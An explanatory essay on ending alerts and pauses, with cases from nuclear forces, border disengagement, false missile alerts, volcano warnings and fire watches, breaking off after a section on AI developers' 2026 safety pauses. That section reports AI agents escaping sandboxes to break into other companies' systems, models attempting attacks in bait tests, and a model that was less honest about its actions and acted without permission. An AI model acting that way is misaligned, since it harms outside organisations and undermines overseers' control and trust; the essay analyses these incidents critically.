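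The third option answers one of their strongest objections, that an enemy could find and destroy a submarine that had to return to port for its warheads. With the warheads already in the next tube, the submarine can stay hidden while the crew reassembles the missiles. Blair calculated that such a force could keep about 500 warheads and survive even if the other side cheated and attacked.

The two camps nearly agree on central depots. Bailey and Barish warned that an enemy could use only a few weapons to cripple a force stored in a few places. Blair, who rated depots highly for preventing theft and accidents, gave the same warning. He wanted exact counts of warheads, the participation of other nuclear powers and a strict agreed procedure for any country that decided to re-alert. Such a procedure could remove much of the fear from a race to re-alert, because each government would know what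 the other was allowed to do next. No one can test in advance whether governments would follow it in a crisis.

Both camps would therefore object to a stand-down that left a country's forces exposed while they were getting ready again. They disagree about how likely cheating is, how well anyone could detect it, and whether an accidental launch is likely enough to justify the trouble. Kristensen and McKinzie also argue that if there has to be a race to get ready again, three months is better than three hours, because the leaders can talk while it is going on. This is hard to dispute, provided that neither side can win early.

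### India and China

Soldiers facing each other across a border have a similar problem. In May 2020 Indian and Chinese troops began a series of confrontations on their disputed Himalayan frontier in eastern Ladakh. On 6 June their commanders agreed to start pulling back. Nine days later, by India's account, an Indian party went to check whether Chinese soldiers had left a position in the Galwan valley and found that they had not. The two sides fought with clubs and stones, and twenty Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese died in the deadliest clash between the two armies in decades. China blamed the Indian troops for starting it, but on either account it happened while the two sides were supposed to be standing down.

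India describes standing down in three stages. In disengagement, troops who are face to face move apart. In de-escalation, the reserves behind them pull back. In de-induction, the extra forces return to their usual bases. Disengagement alone took more than four years.

| Date | Place |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Galwan valley |
| February 2021 | Both shores of Pangong Lake |
| August 2021 | Gogra |
| September 2022 | Hot Springs |
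| October 2024 | Depsang and Demchok |

The withdrawal at Pangong Lake was the most elaborate. The Indian defence minister told parliament that both armies would move back in a "phased, coordinated and verified manner". Tanks left first, then infantry, and both sides dismantled what they had built. The operation took about ten days. Their commanders were to meet within 48 hours of completing the withdrawal to discuss the remaining places.

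Some Indian critics thought India had given up too much. In August 2020 its troops had occupied heights south of the lake that overlooked Chinese positions, and they withdrew from those heights in the exchange. The armies didn't settle Depsang and Demchok for another three years and eight months. No one can know whether holding the heights would have brought a quicker settlement there. But as the criticism suggests, a side that stands down one place at a time may trade its best position early and have little left to offer for the rest.

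Several of the early agreements also created buffer zones where neither army would patrol. The zones make another clash less likely and cheating easier to see from the air, but they keep soldiers and herders out of land they used before. The 2024 agreement instead allowed patrols to resume at Depsang and Demchok, coordinated so that they would not meet.

De-escalation is harder because withdrawing equal distances can leave one side more exposed. China has a high, fairly flat plateau with good roads behind its side of the frontier, while Indian troops have to cross mountain passes. If both armies withdrew a hundred kilometres, the Chinese could probably return first, just as one nuclear power might re-alert its missiles before the other. A fairer agreement would be based on the hours each army needs to return, the measure Blair used for warheads, but better roads would change those times and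 each government would dispute the other's estimate.

In August 2025 the two governments agreed to discuss de-escalation, starting with its principles and methods. By late that year neither had announced a large withdrawal, and tens of thousands of extra troops on each side were preparing for their sixth winter in the mountains.

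## How is a stand-down announced so that everyone acts on it?

A stand-down between rivals also signals to the other side, but most stand-down messages go to the sender's own people. These messages are harder to write than alerts. An alert can be short because almost everyone who hears it has to do the same thing, such as take shelter. By the time the alert ends, people are in different places doing different jobs, and some should stop before others.

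### What the message has to do

A stand-down message should reach everyone the alert reached. Anyone who misses it will stay in a shelter, or keep a bomber ready, after the others have stopped. The sender seldom has a full list of who heard the alert, especially once people have passed it on, so it is safest to send the stand-down through every channel that carried the alert.

The message also needs proof that it is genuine. Believing a false all-clear is usually more dangerous than believing a false alarm, so people are right to be suspicious of one. Sending the all-clear through the same official system as the alert gives it the same proof of authenticity.

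A stand-down announcement has to state what ends and what stays in force, because an organisation that steps down one level at a time keeps some of its measures. The people who receive it should also acknowledge it. Suppose a commander sends a stand-down order to 40 units, and each has a 98 per cent chance of receiving it. The chance that all 40 receive it is only 45 per cent. If the units must acknowledge the order, and the commander repeats it once to any that don't, that chance rises to 98 per cent.

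### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The recording that started the drill included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also, against the agency's procedures, "this is not a drill". One officer, who later wrote that they had heard only the second phrase, sent a real missile alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state. Wiley (2018) gave this timeline to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting and telephone regulator, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

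| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sent the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounded, and the watch centre learned that the alert had gone to the public |
| 8:09 | The agency's director told the governor that it was false |
| 8:10 | The director confirmed with the military that there had been no launch, and the agency told the Honolulu police |
| 8:12 | The agency cancelled retransmission of the alert |
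| 8:13 to 8:26 | Staff contacted county agencies and broadcasters, while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines |
| 8:20 | The agency posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no missile |
| 8:24 | The governor shared the post; he had not known his Twitter password |
| 8:27 | Staff met to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | They telephoned FEMA, the federal emergency agency |
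| 8:31 | A deputy branch chief logged in and began creating the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction went out |

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false, and cancelled it within five. But the cancellation only instructed equipment to stop repeating the alert. As the agency explained that day, this would have spared people who were just getting off a plane (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, 2018). It sent nothing to people who had already received the alert and were looking for shelter, and the warning stayed on their phones.

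The agency had never expected to issue a false alert, so it had no procedure for correcting one. Twenty of the 38 minutes passed before staff met to discuss using the alert systems. Creating and sending the correction took another 14 minutes because the software's menu had no ready-made retraction. The text that finally reached people's phones read, "False Alarm. There is no missile threat or danger to the State of Hawaii."

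Whether the state needed permission to retract the alert received a lot of attention afterwards. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that state workers had mistakenly believed they needed FEMA's approval, and the agency's statement that day referred to "authorization" from FEMA. McAvoy and Jones, in *FEMA says Hawaii didn't need approval to retract missile alert*, reported FEMA's reply that the state had had the authority to retract alerts since 2012. A spokesman for the state agency said it had asked only for clarification. On Wiley's timeline, the call caused very little delay. Staff got through on their second attempt, and 45 seconds later everyone agreed which category of message to use. The belief could have done more harm if it discouraged staff from trying earlier, but the timeline gives no sign of that.

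Meanwhile the agency was using channels that reached fewer people than the alert had. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) quotes the state's review, which found that overloaded wireless networks had kept key officials from reaching each other by phone. Agency staff had access to priority calling services made for such emergencies, but none reported using them. However, the FCC did not find that congestion had stopped staff from reaching FEMA or local authorities.

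Even the alert system doesn't reach everyone. The FCC's *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2018) notes that some subscribers received neither the false alert nor the correction. Phone companies said one reason for such gaps is that a phone on a 3G network can't receive an alert until the user's call or data session ends. A missile warning makes people ring their families, so some of those who most needed the correction may have been the hardest to reach.

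The agency has since written a template for correcting false alerts, and it now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. The two-officer rule should prevent most mistakes like this one. If the rule also covers corrections, it could slow them, though not by much when both officers are in the room. One of the FCC's final recommendations is that agencies must correct a false alert over the same systems that sent it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018).

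### A conference that launched an aircraft

In June 1980 the American military had to call off a response to missiles that did not exist. NORAD, the air-defence command, collected data from satellites and radars and passed its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup command post. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo to President Jimmy Carter, the number soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

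In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain how officers recognised the mistake within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The missiles on the screens appeared in no order that would make sense in an attack, and the command posts saw different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screens showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

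By then several units had acted, and they stood down in different ways.

| Unit | What it had done | How it came down |
|---|---|---|
| SAC's bomber and tanker crews | Boarded and started engines | Shut down engines but stayed aboard; SAC ended the alert 33 minutes after the first false display |
| The national airborne command post, near Washington | Taxied into position for take-off | Held in place once the Pentagon's screens had cleared |
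| The Pacific Command's airborne command post | Prepared for take-off when senior officers began a conference | Took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat |

The order to the bomber crews was a good partial stand-down because it stated both what to stop and what to keep doing. It was also lucky that they stayed aboard, since SAC's screens soon showed missiles again.

The Pacific aircraft took off because of the way the Pentagon tried to end the incident. The duty officer there called a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders, to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But this was also a step up in the alert procedure, so the Pacific Command got its airborne command post ready to fly. The aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for hours on what became a routine alert flight. *3/6 June False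 Indications* (Budura, 1980) records that the Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of missiles.

A White House fact sheet in the National Security Archive's collection attributes the launch to the warnings themselves rather than to the conference. But it was written within two days of the incident, when nobody yet knew the cause. The senators' report and the Department of Defense's memo, both written later, attribute the launch to the conference.

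Hawaii had a milder version of this problem. Its alert system had no category for a false alarm, so the agency sent its correction as a "Civil Emergency Message". In both cases, people had to use part of the alarm system to say there was no cause for alarm. The wording of Hawaii's correction made this clear, but the crew in the Pacific acted on the type of call.

On 6 June NORAD tried to find the fault by setting up its computers as they had been three days earlier, and reproduced the false warning. SAC's crews started their engines again, but this time the alert ended after 17 minutes. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), nobody called a threat assessment conference and the national airborne command post did not move. That probably helped end the alert quickly, although officers had also seen the same fault on 3 June.

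Afterwards the command posts kept a voice line permanently open, so an officer who saw missiles on a screen could immediately ask whether anyone else saw them. NORAD changed its test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. It also installed a display that showed its own officers what it was sending to the other command posts, which they had been unable to see before.

### "Cancelled" and "stand down"

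In England's National Health Service, hospitals and ambulance services use four fixed messages for a major incident, which NHS England's *NHS Emergency Preparedness Resilience and Response Framework* (2022) sets out:

- "Major incident – standby": a major incident may follow, so prepare.
- "Major incident declared – activate plan": start the plan and call in extra resources.
- "Major incident – cancelled": disregard either of the messages above.
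- "Major incident stand down": all live casualties have left the scene.

The *Major Incident Plan* of Provide, a local health organisation, distinguishes "cancelled" from "stand down", although in everyday English both seem to mean that it's over. "Cancelled" means that the situation is less serious than people thought and won't need special arrangements. "Stand down" means that the organisation has finished its response and is returning to normal working.

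A hospital could make a serious mistake if it confused a cancellation with a report that the scene is clear. After a cancellation, it can send the extra surgeons home and restart its planned operations. But when the ambulance service reports that the scene is clear, the hospital's busiest hours may still be ahead, with patients on the road and others waiting for surgery. The ambulance commander should therefore say, where possible, whether any casualties are still on their way. Each organisation then decides for itself when to stand down, because only the hospital, for example, knows how many patients it still has to treat.

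The two messages also differ in who may send them. Only the organisation that declared the incident can cancel it, which prevents an outsider from calling off the response because of a rumour.

Both the Hawaiian alert and the warnings of 1980 would count as "cancelled" in this vocabulary. But the word would not have worked for the public in Hawaii, who heard nothing for eight minutes after the agency "cancelled" its alert at 8:12. A fixed vocabulary helps only people who have learned it, so a message to the public has to explain what it means. NHS England's guidance on critical incidents adds that health staff who pass on a report by voice should ask the receiver to repeat it.

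### One number, four danger zones

A numbered scale also has a fixed set of terms, and people can learn the wrong meanings from experience. During the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, the Philippine volcano institute, PHIVOLCS, announced an alert level with a danger zone, a circle around the summit that people should leave. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, gives the dates.

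| Date | Alert level | Radius of danger zone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 1991 | 3 | 10 km |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km |
| 15 June | 5 | 40 km |
| 18 June | 5 | 20 km |
| 4 September | 3 | 10 km |
| 14 July 1992 | 5 | 10 km |

Level 5 was used with four different danger radii in thirteen months. The level described the volcano and the radius described where people were in danger, so the two could change separately. On 18 June 1991, PHIVOLCS halved the radius but left the level at 5. Anyone 30 kilometres away who heard only the level would not have known they were now outside the danger zone.

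The confusion caused trouble in July 1992, when PHIVOLCS returned to level 5 for the new lava dome but kept the danger zone at 10 kilometres because this eruption was much less explosive. Some officials remembered what level 5 had meant the year before. On the night of 15 July, one town council ordered people to leave villages between 10 and 20 kilometres from the summit and provided vehicles. One of these communities was already living in a relocation centre. An official later said the council wanted to play it safe.

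Tayag and colleagues surveyed 130 households in that outer ring, where PHIVOLCS had recommended no evacuation. Eight per cent had been ordered to leave, some by officials and some by radio. Few obeyed in full, but one community sent its women, children, elderly and sick to evacuation centres, where they stayed for about three months. Because PHIVOLCS had not issued these orders, it could not lift them by changing its own alert level or zone.

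The scheme's wording also misled people. It defined Level 4 as an eruption "possible within 24 hours". PHIVOLCS meant that an eruption could come at any time, but some people thought one would happen within 24 hours, or exactly 24 hours later. In December 1992 PHIVOLCS changed the phrase to "within hours to days" and separated large eruptions from small ones. Tayag and colleagues thought that people could be kept from confusing levels with zones either by tying each level to a fixed zone or by deliberately separating the two. They doubted that fixed zones would work, because eruptions vary too much.

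Getting the message to everyone was hard too. In an earlier survey of 234 people in 1991, 86 per cent had received an evacuation order, but 30 per cent of those got it at least two days late. In communities with an active local organisation, everyone heard the order. A stand-down may well reach people even more slowly, since few treat it as urgent.

### Wording the message

These cases show how messages failed but don't compare wordings, so the advice drawn from them is mostly common sense. The most useful step is to write the stand-down message in advance, along with the alert, and to decide who may send it. That would have saved Hawaii most of its 38-minute delay. The message should name the alert it ends and make clear whether the danger has passed or never existed. It should list places and actions as well as any level number, even where the level has a special label when it is being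 lowered, as at Taal. Clock times are safer than phrases such as "within 24 hours".

It also helps to leave a gap between sending the message and the time it takes effect, so that someone can chase the teams that haven't replied. Here is an illustration for an invented chemical works:

> **STAND-DOWN: gas alert at Harwick Works, declared at 06:10 on Tuesday 4 March**
>
> Crews sealed the leak at Tank 7 at 21:30 on Tuesday. Gas readings have been normal since 23:00.
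>
> The order to stay indoors in Harwick village and the ban on work in Areas A and B **end at 14:00 today, Wednesday 5 March**.
>
> Area C **stays closed until you receive another message**. Until then, the night team will also keep checking the gas monitors every hour.
>
> If the siren sounds again, go indoors at once.
>
> Issued by J. Marsh, incident director, who declared the alert. To check that this message is genuine, ring the control room on the number printed on your site card.
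>
> **Team leaders:** reply by 13:30 with your team's name, what it will restart at 14:00 and what it will not. The control room will ring any team that has not replied.

The villagers' version could leave out the last paragraph. It should go to every phone, loudspeaker and radio station that carried the alert. If the alarm had been false, the heading would be "CANCELLED: FALSE ALARM", followed by a statement that there had been no leak, and the order to stay indoors would end immediately.

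## What happens when an alert is lowered too soon?

An attack that follows a stand-down may not mean that someone stood down too early, although people usually conclude that it does. The old alert might not have stopped the attack, or might not have lasted until it came. In Israel in 1973 and Hawaii in 1940–41, two standard warnings against relaxing, the stand-down itself probably did less harm than the failure to go back on alert.

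### Israel, 1973

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which it had lost in 1967. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, began to prepare for war under an alert called Blue-White. Eli Zeira, the new head of military intelligence, thought an attack was very unlikely. No attack came in May, and Israel lifted the alert on 12 August.

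Blue-White is commonly said to have cost 60 million Israeli pounds, about $14 million at the time. Some of the money had lasting benefits, since the army formed new units early and moved equipment closer to the fronts. But the army called up few reservists. Most of Israel's fighting strength was in its reserves, and the country could not take so many people away from their jobs for months.

Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, 55 days after the alert ended. The stand-down did little direct harm, because Blue-White had not put reservists at the front, and those were what Israel lacked that afternoon.

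The indirect harm is harder to judge. When the spring passed without war, Zeira looked right and Elazar looked wrong. On the "cry wolf" reading, this made Elazar slower to ask for another expensive mobilisation in the autumn, and ministers readier to believe Zeira. If so, they read too much into one correct forecast, since someone who predicted no war every month would also have been right in May. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, also said later that he had considered attacking in May and put it off. If that is true, Zeira was right only because Sadat changed his mind.

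Public pressure led the government to set up a commission of inquiry that November under the chief justice, Shimon Agranat, according to Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War*. The commission's mandate, set out in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, concentrated on intelligence and readiness in the days before the war, so the spring alert was mostly background. In its partial report, published in English as *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), the commission found that the attack had taken the army by surprise. It put much of the blame on "the conception", the theory that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. It also criticised Zeira for promising enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and Elazar for relying on that promise.

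A quiet May would have seemed to confirm the theory. By autumn, intelligence officers could explain away almost any sign of war. When Prime Minister Golda Meir asked about the Arab armies' preparations, they told her that "the alert stems from their fear of us", according to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020).

Several writers give reasons to doubt that the false alarm explains much. The day before the war, five of military intelligence's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, even though they had lived through the same quiet May as everyone else. The generals and ministers saw only the agency's official estimate and did not know that its own analysts disagreed with it. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts more weight on Zeira's conduct, including his failure to switch on secret listening devices that Elazar believed were working.

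Other accounts focus on the politicians. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, uses memoirs and declassified documents to re-examine whether intelligence officers or ministers were to blame. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* describes a plan, "the Scenario", in which Israel would repel an invasion while the United States stalled ceasefire resolutions at the United Nations. If leaders were counting on that, their calm in October had little to do with the May alert. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, blames over-confidence throughout the country and adds that leaders feared full mobilisation would cause escalation.

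The false alarm may have made Elazar and the ministers more hesitant, but it did not stop Elazar from acting. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line on 5 October. He still lacked the reserves. Israel had been able to rely on a small standing army only because it expected to mobilise in time, and it had planned on at least 48 hours' warning. A definite warning reached Meir before dawn on the 6th, and she approved a large call-up about five hours before the attack.

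### Hawaii, 1940

On 17 June 1940, the day France asked Germany for an armistice, the War Department ordered Major General Charles Herron, the Army's commander in Hawaii, to prepare his whole command for a possible raid from across the Pacific. He was to maintain the alert until further orders and avoid alarming the public, perhaps by presenting it as manoeuvres. Herron sent his troops to their positions and issued live ammunition to the anti-aircraft guns. The Navy had received no matching order, and the fleet's commander had to ask Washington whether the alert was an exercise.

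The end of the alert was even less clear. Herron later remembered about six weeks of full alert, but according to other accounts Washington eased it after a month, with some patrols continuing. No raid had come, and few people in Hawaii can have known whether the alert had been real or a drill.

Easing the alert did no direct harm. Japan's navy began seriously planning to attack Pearl Harbor only around the end of 1940, and no garrison could have stayed at full alert for almost eighteen months, until December 1941.

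Officials had not forgotten the danger either. In January 1941 the Navy secretary, Frank Knox, listed the threats to Pearl Harbor in order of importance and probability: bombing from the air, torpedo attack from the air, and sabotage. *Critical Period*, part of the Army Pearl Harbor Board's report, presents this list alongside an admiral's testimony that when Knox visited Hawaii just after the attack, his first remark was that no one in Washington had expected it.

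On 27 November 1941 Washington warned Herron's successor, Lieutenant General Walter Short, that Japan might attack at any moment, but told him again not to alarm civilians. Herron had used a single, all-out alert. Short had recently introduced three levels and chose the lowest, which guarded against sabotage. His airmen parked their planes close together so that sentries could watch them, which also made them easy to bomb. Short told Washington that he had alerted his command against sabotage, and nobody there told him it was not enough.

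In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter counted earlier false alarms among the reasons commanders responded weakly in December 1941. She also stressed that the later warnings were ambiguous enough for people to read them as confirming what they already expected.

False alarms may well have dulled the garrison's response, but they don't explain Short's decision well, because he took command in February 1941, after the 1940 alert. The way that alert ended probably mattered more, because it left no agreed list of signs that would bring the full alert back. Washington had also ordered the 1940 alert so plainly that a commander in Hawaii could reasonably expect an equally plain order if the danger returned.

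### Watching for a fire to come back

The best protection against an early stand-down is a good residual watch. Firefighters have made it routine.

A fuel fire in a ship's engine room can reignite after the crew has put it out, because the surrounding metal is still hot. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Machinery Space Firefighting Doctrine for Class Bravo Fires* (2009), which may have changed since, requires a "reflash watch". Crew members stay with charged foam hoses, ready to put out any new flames, and someone reports when the watch is in place. Other crew members can then clear the smoke and test the air.

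Returning to normal can restart a fire, because clearing the smoke brings in fresh air. *Post Fire Reentry Procedure*, from an American military boat manual, requires the crew member who checked the engine room for signs of reignition to stay there while the fans run for at least fifteen minutes.

Welding poses a similar problem, because a spark can smoulder unseen in sawdust or inside a wall. NFPA 51B, the American standard for welding and other "hot work", requires someone to keep watch after the work ends. SAFTENG's *NFPA 51B* notes that the 2014 edition required the same period as the federal workplace rule, which was half an hour. The 2019 edition raised it to at least an hour, according to BNi Books' *Standard for Fire Prevention During Welding Cutting and Other Hot Work*.

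The best-known evidence for a longer watch comes from insurers. FM Global's *Hot Work Management* (2016) concluded from the insurer's own loss records that the overwhelming majority of hot-work fires start during the work or within 60 minutes of its end. It was published before the standard changed, but that doesn't prove it caused the change. The finding is better evidence that an hour is usually enough than that half an hour was too short, because FM Global doesn't say how many fires started in the second half hour. The common misconception that the hazard ends when the work does is an obstacle to a watch of any length. Guy Colonna, a former engineer at the association that publishes the standard, had led about forty training sessions and met people who believed this, according to NFPA Journal (2021).

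The current edition of the standard dates from 2023, according to Intertek Inform's *Standard for Fire Prevention During Welding, Cutting, and Other Hot Work* (2023). The usual minimum for a fire watch after hot work is still an hour. University of Central Florida's *SB039 Hot Work* (2025) includes this minimum and adds that whoever authorises the work may require longer. But Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Sparks fly* reports that the person responsible may cut the watch to 30 minutes in certain cases.

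FM Global varies the watch according to the building. After the continuous watch, it adds a period of lighter "monitoring" by smoke detectors, cameras, trained staff or a patrol every fifteen minutes.

| Situation | Continuous watch | Lighter monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing exposed that can burn | 30 minutes | None |
| The usual rule | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Hidden spaces in walls or ceilings that can burn | 1 hour | 5 hours |
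| Roofing with a torch | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Roofing with a torch, checked with an infrared camera | 1 hour | 1 hour |

In the last two rows, as in the timing formula, better detection shortens the wait. An infrared camera detects heat before there is smoke, so FM Global halves both periods.

No fixed watch period catches every fire. At one sawmill, workers finished welding and cutting on a Sunday and kept the usual watch of one hour plus three. The area still seemed safe five and a half hours after they finished. About an hour later, a fire broke out. It had already spread inside the walls, where the sprinklers could not reach it. Even the longer, six-hour watch for hidden spaces would have ended about half an hour too soon. FM Global's main advice is therefore to clear away anything that can burn before starting work, but the sawmill workers had only wetted it.

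### What the watch has to specify

A residual watch has to answer four questions, preferably before the alert comes down.

1. **Which signs bring the alert back?** Smoke means the same thing to everyone, but Egyptian troops near the canal could mean an exercise or an invasion. When a sign has an innocent explanation, it is safer to set a trigger that doesn't depend on the explanation. Israel could have decided in August to call up a certain number of reservists whenever the forces facing it passed a certain size, whatever intelligence thought of Sadat's intentions. That would have caused some expensive false alarms, as Egypt exercised often.
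2. **Who may act on them alone?** FM Global gives the person on fire watch the authority to stop unsafe work. Elazar could put the regular army on high alert, but he needed ministers' approval to call up the reserves, so the slowest and most important measure also needed the most discussion.
3. **How fast can the old state return?** The clock should start when the sign appears, and should include the time people spend deciding. An organisation can find the true figure only by practising.
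4. **When does the watch end?** Without an end date, the watch can become another permanent alert, with many of the same costs, or stop when the people doing it get bored. It can also end in steps, as when FM Global replaces a person on the spot with a patrol. The date should reflect how late the danger can return, as the 90 days of surveillance after the Ebola flare-ups did.

### Why a fast return allows an earlier stand-down

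A short calculation shows how much a fast return is worth. Let *v* be the chance that an organisation sees a warning and is ready in time. If being ready prevents the whole extra loss, *L*, the expected loss from being caught off guard falls to

$$L \times (1 - v)$$

This chance depends on how the time needed to restore the alert, *R*, compares with the length of the warning. If warnings last *M* days on average, and short ones are more common than long ones in the usual exponential pattern, then

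$$v = e^{-R/M}$$

The next table puts this smaller loss into the earlier timing formula, with the same invented numbers and an average warning of two days.

| Time to restore the alert | Chance of being ready in time | Wait before standing down |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible to restore | 0% | 15 days |
| 4 days | 14% | 14 days |
| 2 days | 37% | 12 days |
| 1 day | 61% | 10 days |
| 12 hours | 78% | 6 days |
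| 5 hours | 90% | None |

Cutting the time needed to return to high alert from four days to two shortens the wait before standing down by only about two days, but cutting it from twelve hours to five removes the last six days of that wait. A faster return helps most when an organisation can already get back to high alert within the warning time it usually gets. An organisation that needs several days would often benefit more from looking for earlier warnings.

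The calculation also depends on people acting on the warning. If restoring the alert is expensive or may provoke an enemy, they will wait for more certainty, and the effective return time will be longer than in any drill. Israel had both problems in October 1973. A cheap first step, such as calling up a few key units, makes it easier to act on a doubtful sign.

### When a fast return doesn't help

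Naval Sea Systems Command's *Surface Ship Firefighting* (2010) warns that after a large lithium battery catches fire, a surviving cell may discharge internally for many hours and then ignite too. A cell can throw out a fireball within seconds and with almost no warning, so a sailor standing next to it may be hurt before he can use his hose. The Navy therefore advises crews to look for hot cells with a thermal camera and keep away from them until they cool.

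With other dangers, the first clear sign is the harm itself. If the Army National Guard lets its helicopters fly again before anyone has fixed a fault, the next sign of the fault may be another fatal crash. Grounding the fleet again within an hour would protect only the other crews. For that first crash, *v* is close to zero, so the wait in the example goes back to the full fifteen days. Being able to ground the fleet again quickly is therefore no reason to skip the wait, though the Guard could reduce the risk by testing the suspected part on the ground or by returning a few aircraft to service before the rest.

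## How have AI developers ended their safety pauses?

In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training and testing after their own models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI halted work again in September. Both have since restarted most of the halted work, and nearly everything known about how they did so comes from their own statements.

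Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. Developers call each set of tasks, with its software and scoring, an environment. The models often run code as they work, so developers keep them in a sandbox, a computer system sealed off from others. A model that isn't running can't break out of its sandbox, so a pause without incidents isn't evidence that restarting is safe.

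### A restart in early July

OpenAI had already restarted some work too early. By 4 July its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had destabilised an internal server and caused an outage. OpenAI's report on that month's events describes how its security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack, then resumed before staff had grasped the wider implications of what the agents had been doing. Later in July, agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

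The repairs were real, but they mainly showed that the server worked again. The IAEA's nuclear guide would require an explanation of why further trouble was unlikely, and by OpenAI's own account, nobody at the company could yet have given one.

### Four pauses and how they ended

The table covers the four pauses that followed. Most of it comes from three company posts: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). The September column relies on later statements by OpenAI and news reports about them.

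| | OpenAI, after Hugging Face | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, cyber evaluations | Anthropic, training environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, from 20 September | External tests of pre-release models for several weeks; internal tests briefly | Higher-risk environments for pre-release models, for several weeks |
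| What came back first | A limited, more secure way to execute code | Training and internal use together, on 1 October | Internal tests | Most environments |
| What came back last | The largest run, on 28 August; some small runs were still on hold on 1 September | Not reported | External tests, by 31 August | Some were still paused on 31 August |
| Evidence offered | New security requirements in place | Attack tests by AI agents, followed by repairs | New automatic monitoring, a review of past runs, stronger sandboxes, rules for partners | New automatic monitoring; manual review for some |
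| Who approved | Not named | Not named in news reports | Not named | Not named |
| Outside check on the restart | None disclosed | None reported | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Public told of the pause | 18 August | Within about a week | 31 August | 31 August |
| Public told of the restart | 18 August and 1 September | 23 October | 31 August | 31 August |

### Job by job at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed more changes first. This resembles the IAEA's advice to end a nuclear emergency area by area.

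OpenAI was adding one set of restrictions while lifting another. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing any internal activity that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. According to Forkast, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), told TIME that "we are very far from everything running back to normal".

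OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new systems first. This order made sense because that work produces the evidence other projects need before they can restart.

OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It had explained on 18 August that it would first train and test at a smaller scale to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Davis-Besse's operators took a similar step when they pressurised the cooling system without a nuclear reaction. But smaller training runs could miss worrying behaviour that appears only in more capable models.

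When OpenAI announced the restart, it said the new safety and security requirements were in place. It didn't say what it had learned from the smaller runs, or why some small experimental runs were still on hold after the largest had resumed. The same post reported that in simulated tests with bait, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI offered these results as evidence about releasing Astra, and the largest run was meant to produce future versions of that model.

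A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. By the usual rule of thumb, if there are no attempts in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Anthropic points out that developers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, 5,000 runs would produce about 15 attempts.

Restarting training differs from restarting a repaired reactor because training is meant to change the model, while the reactor remains much the same machine. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to press ahead without permission. This case was separate from the September training pause, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted at length in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but it is still a good reason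 not to let one version's test results justify training the next.

### Eleven days in September

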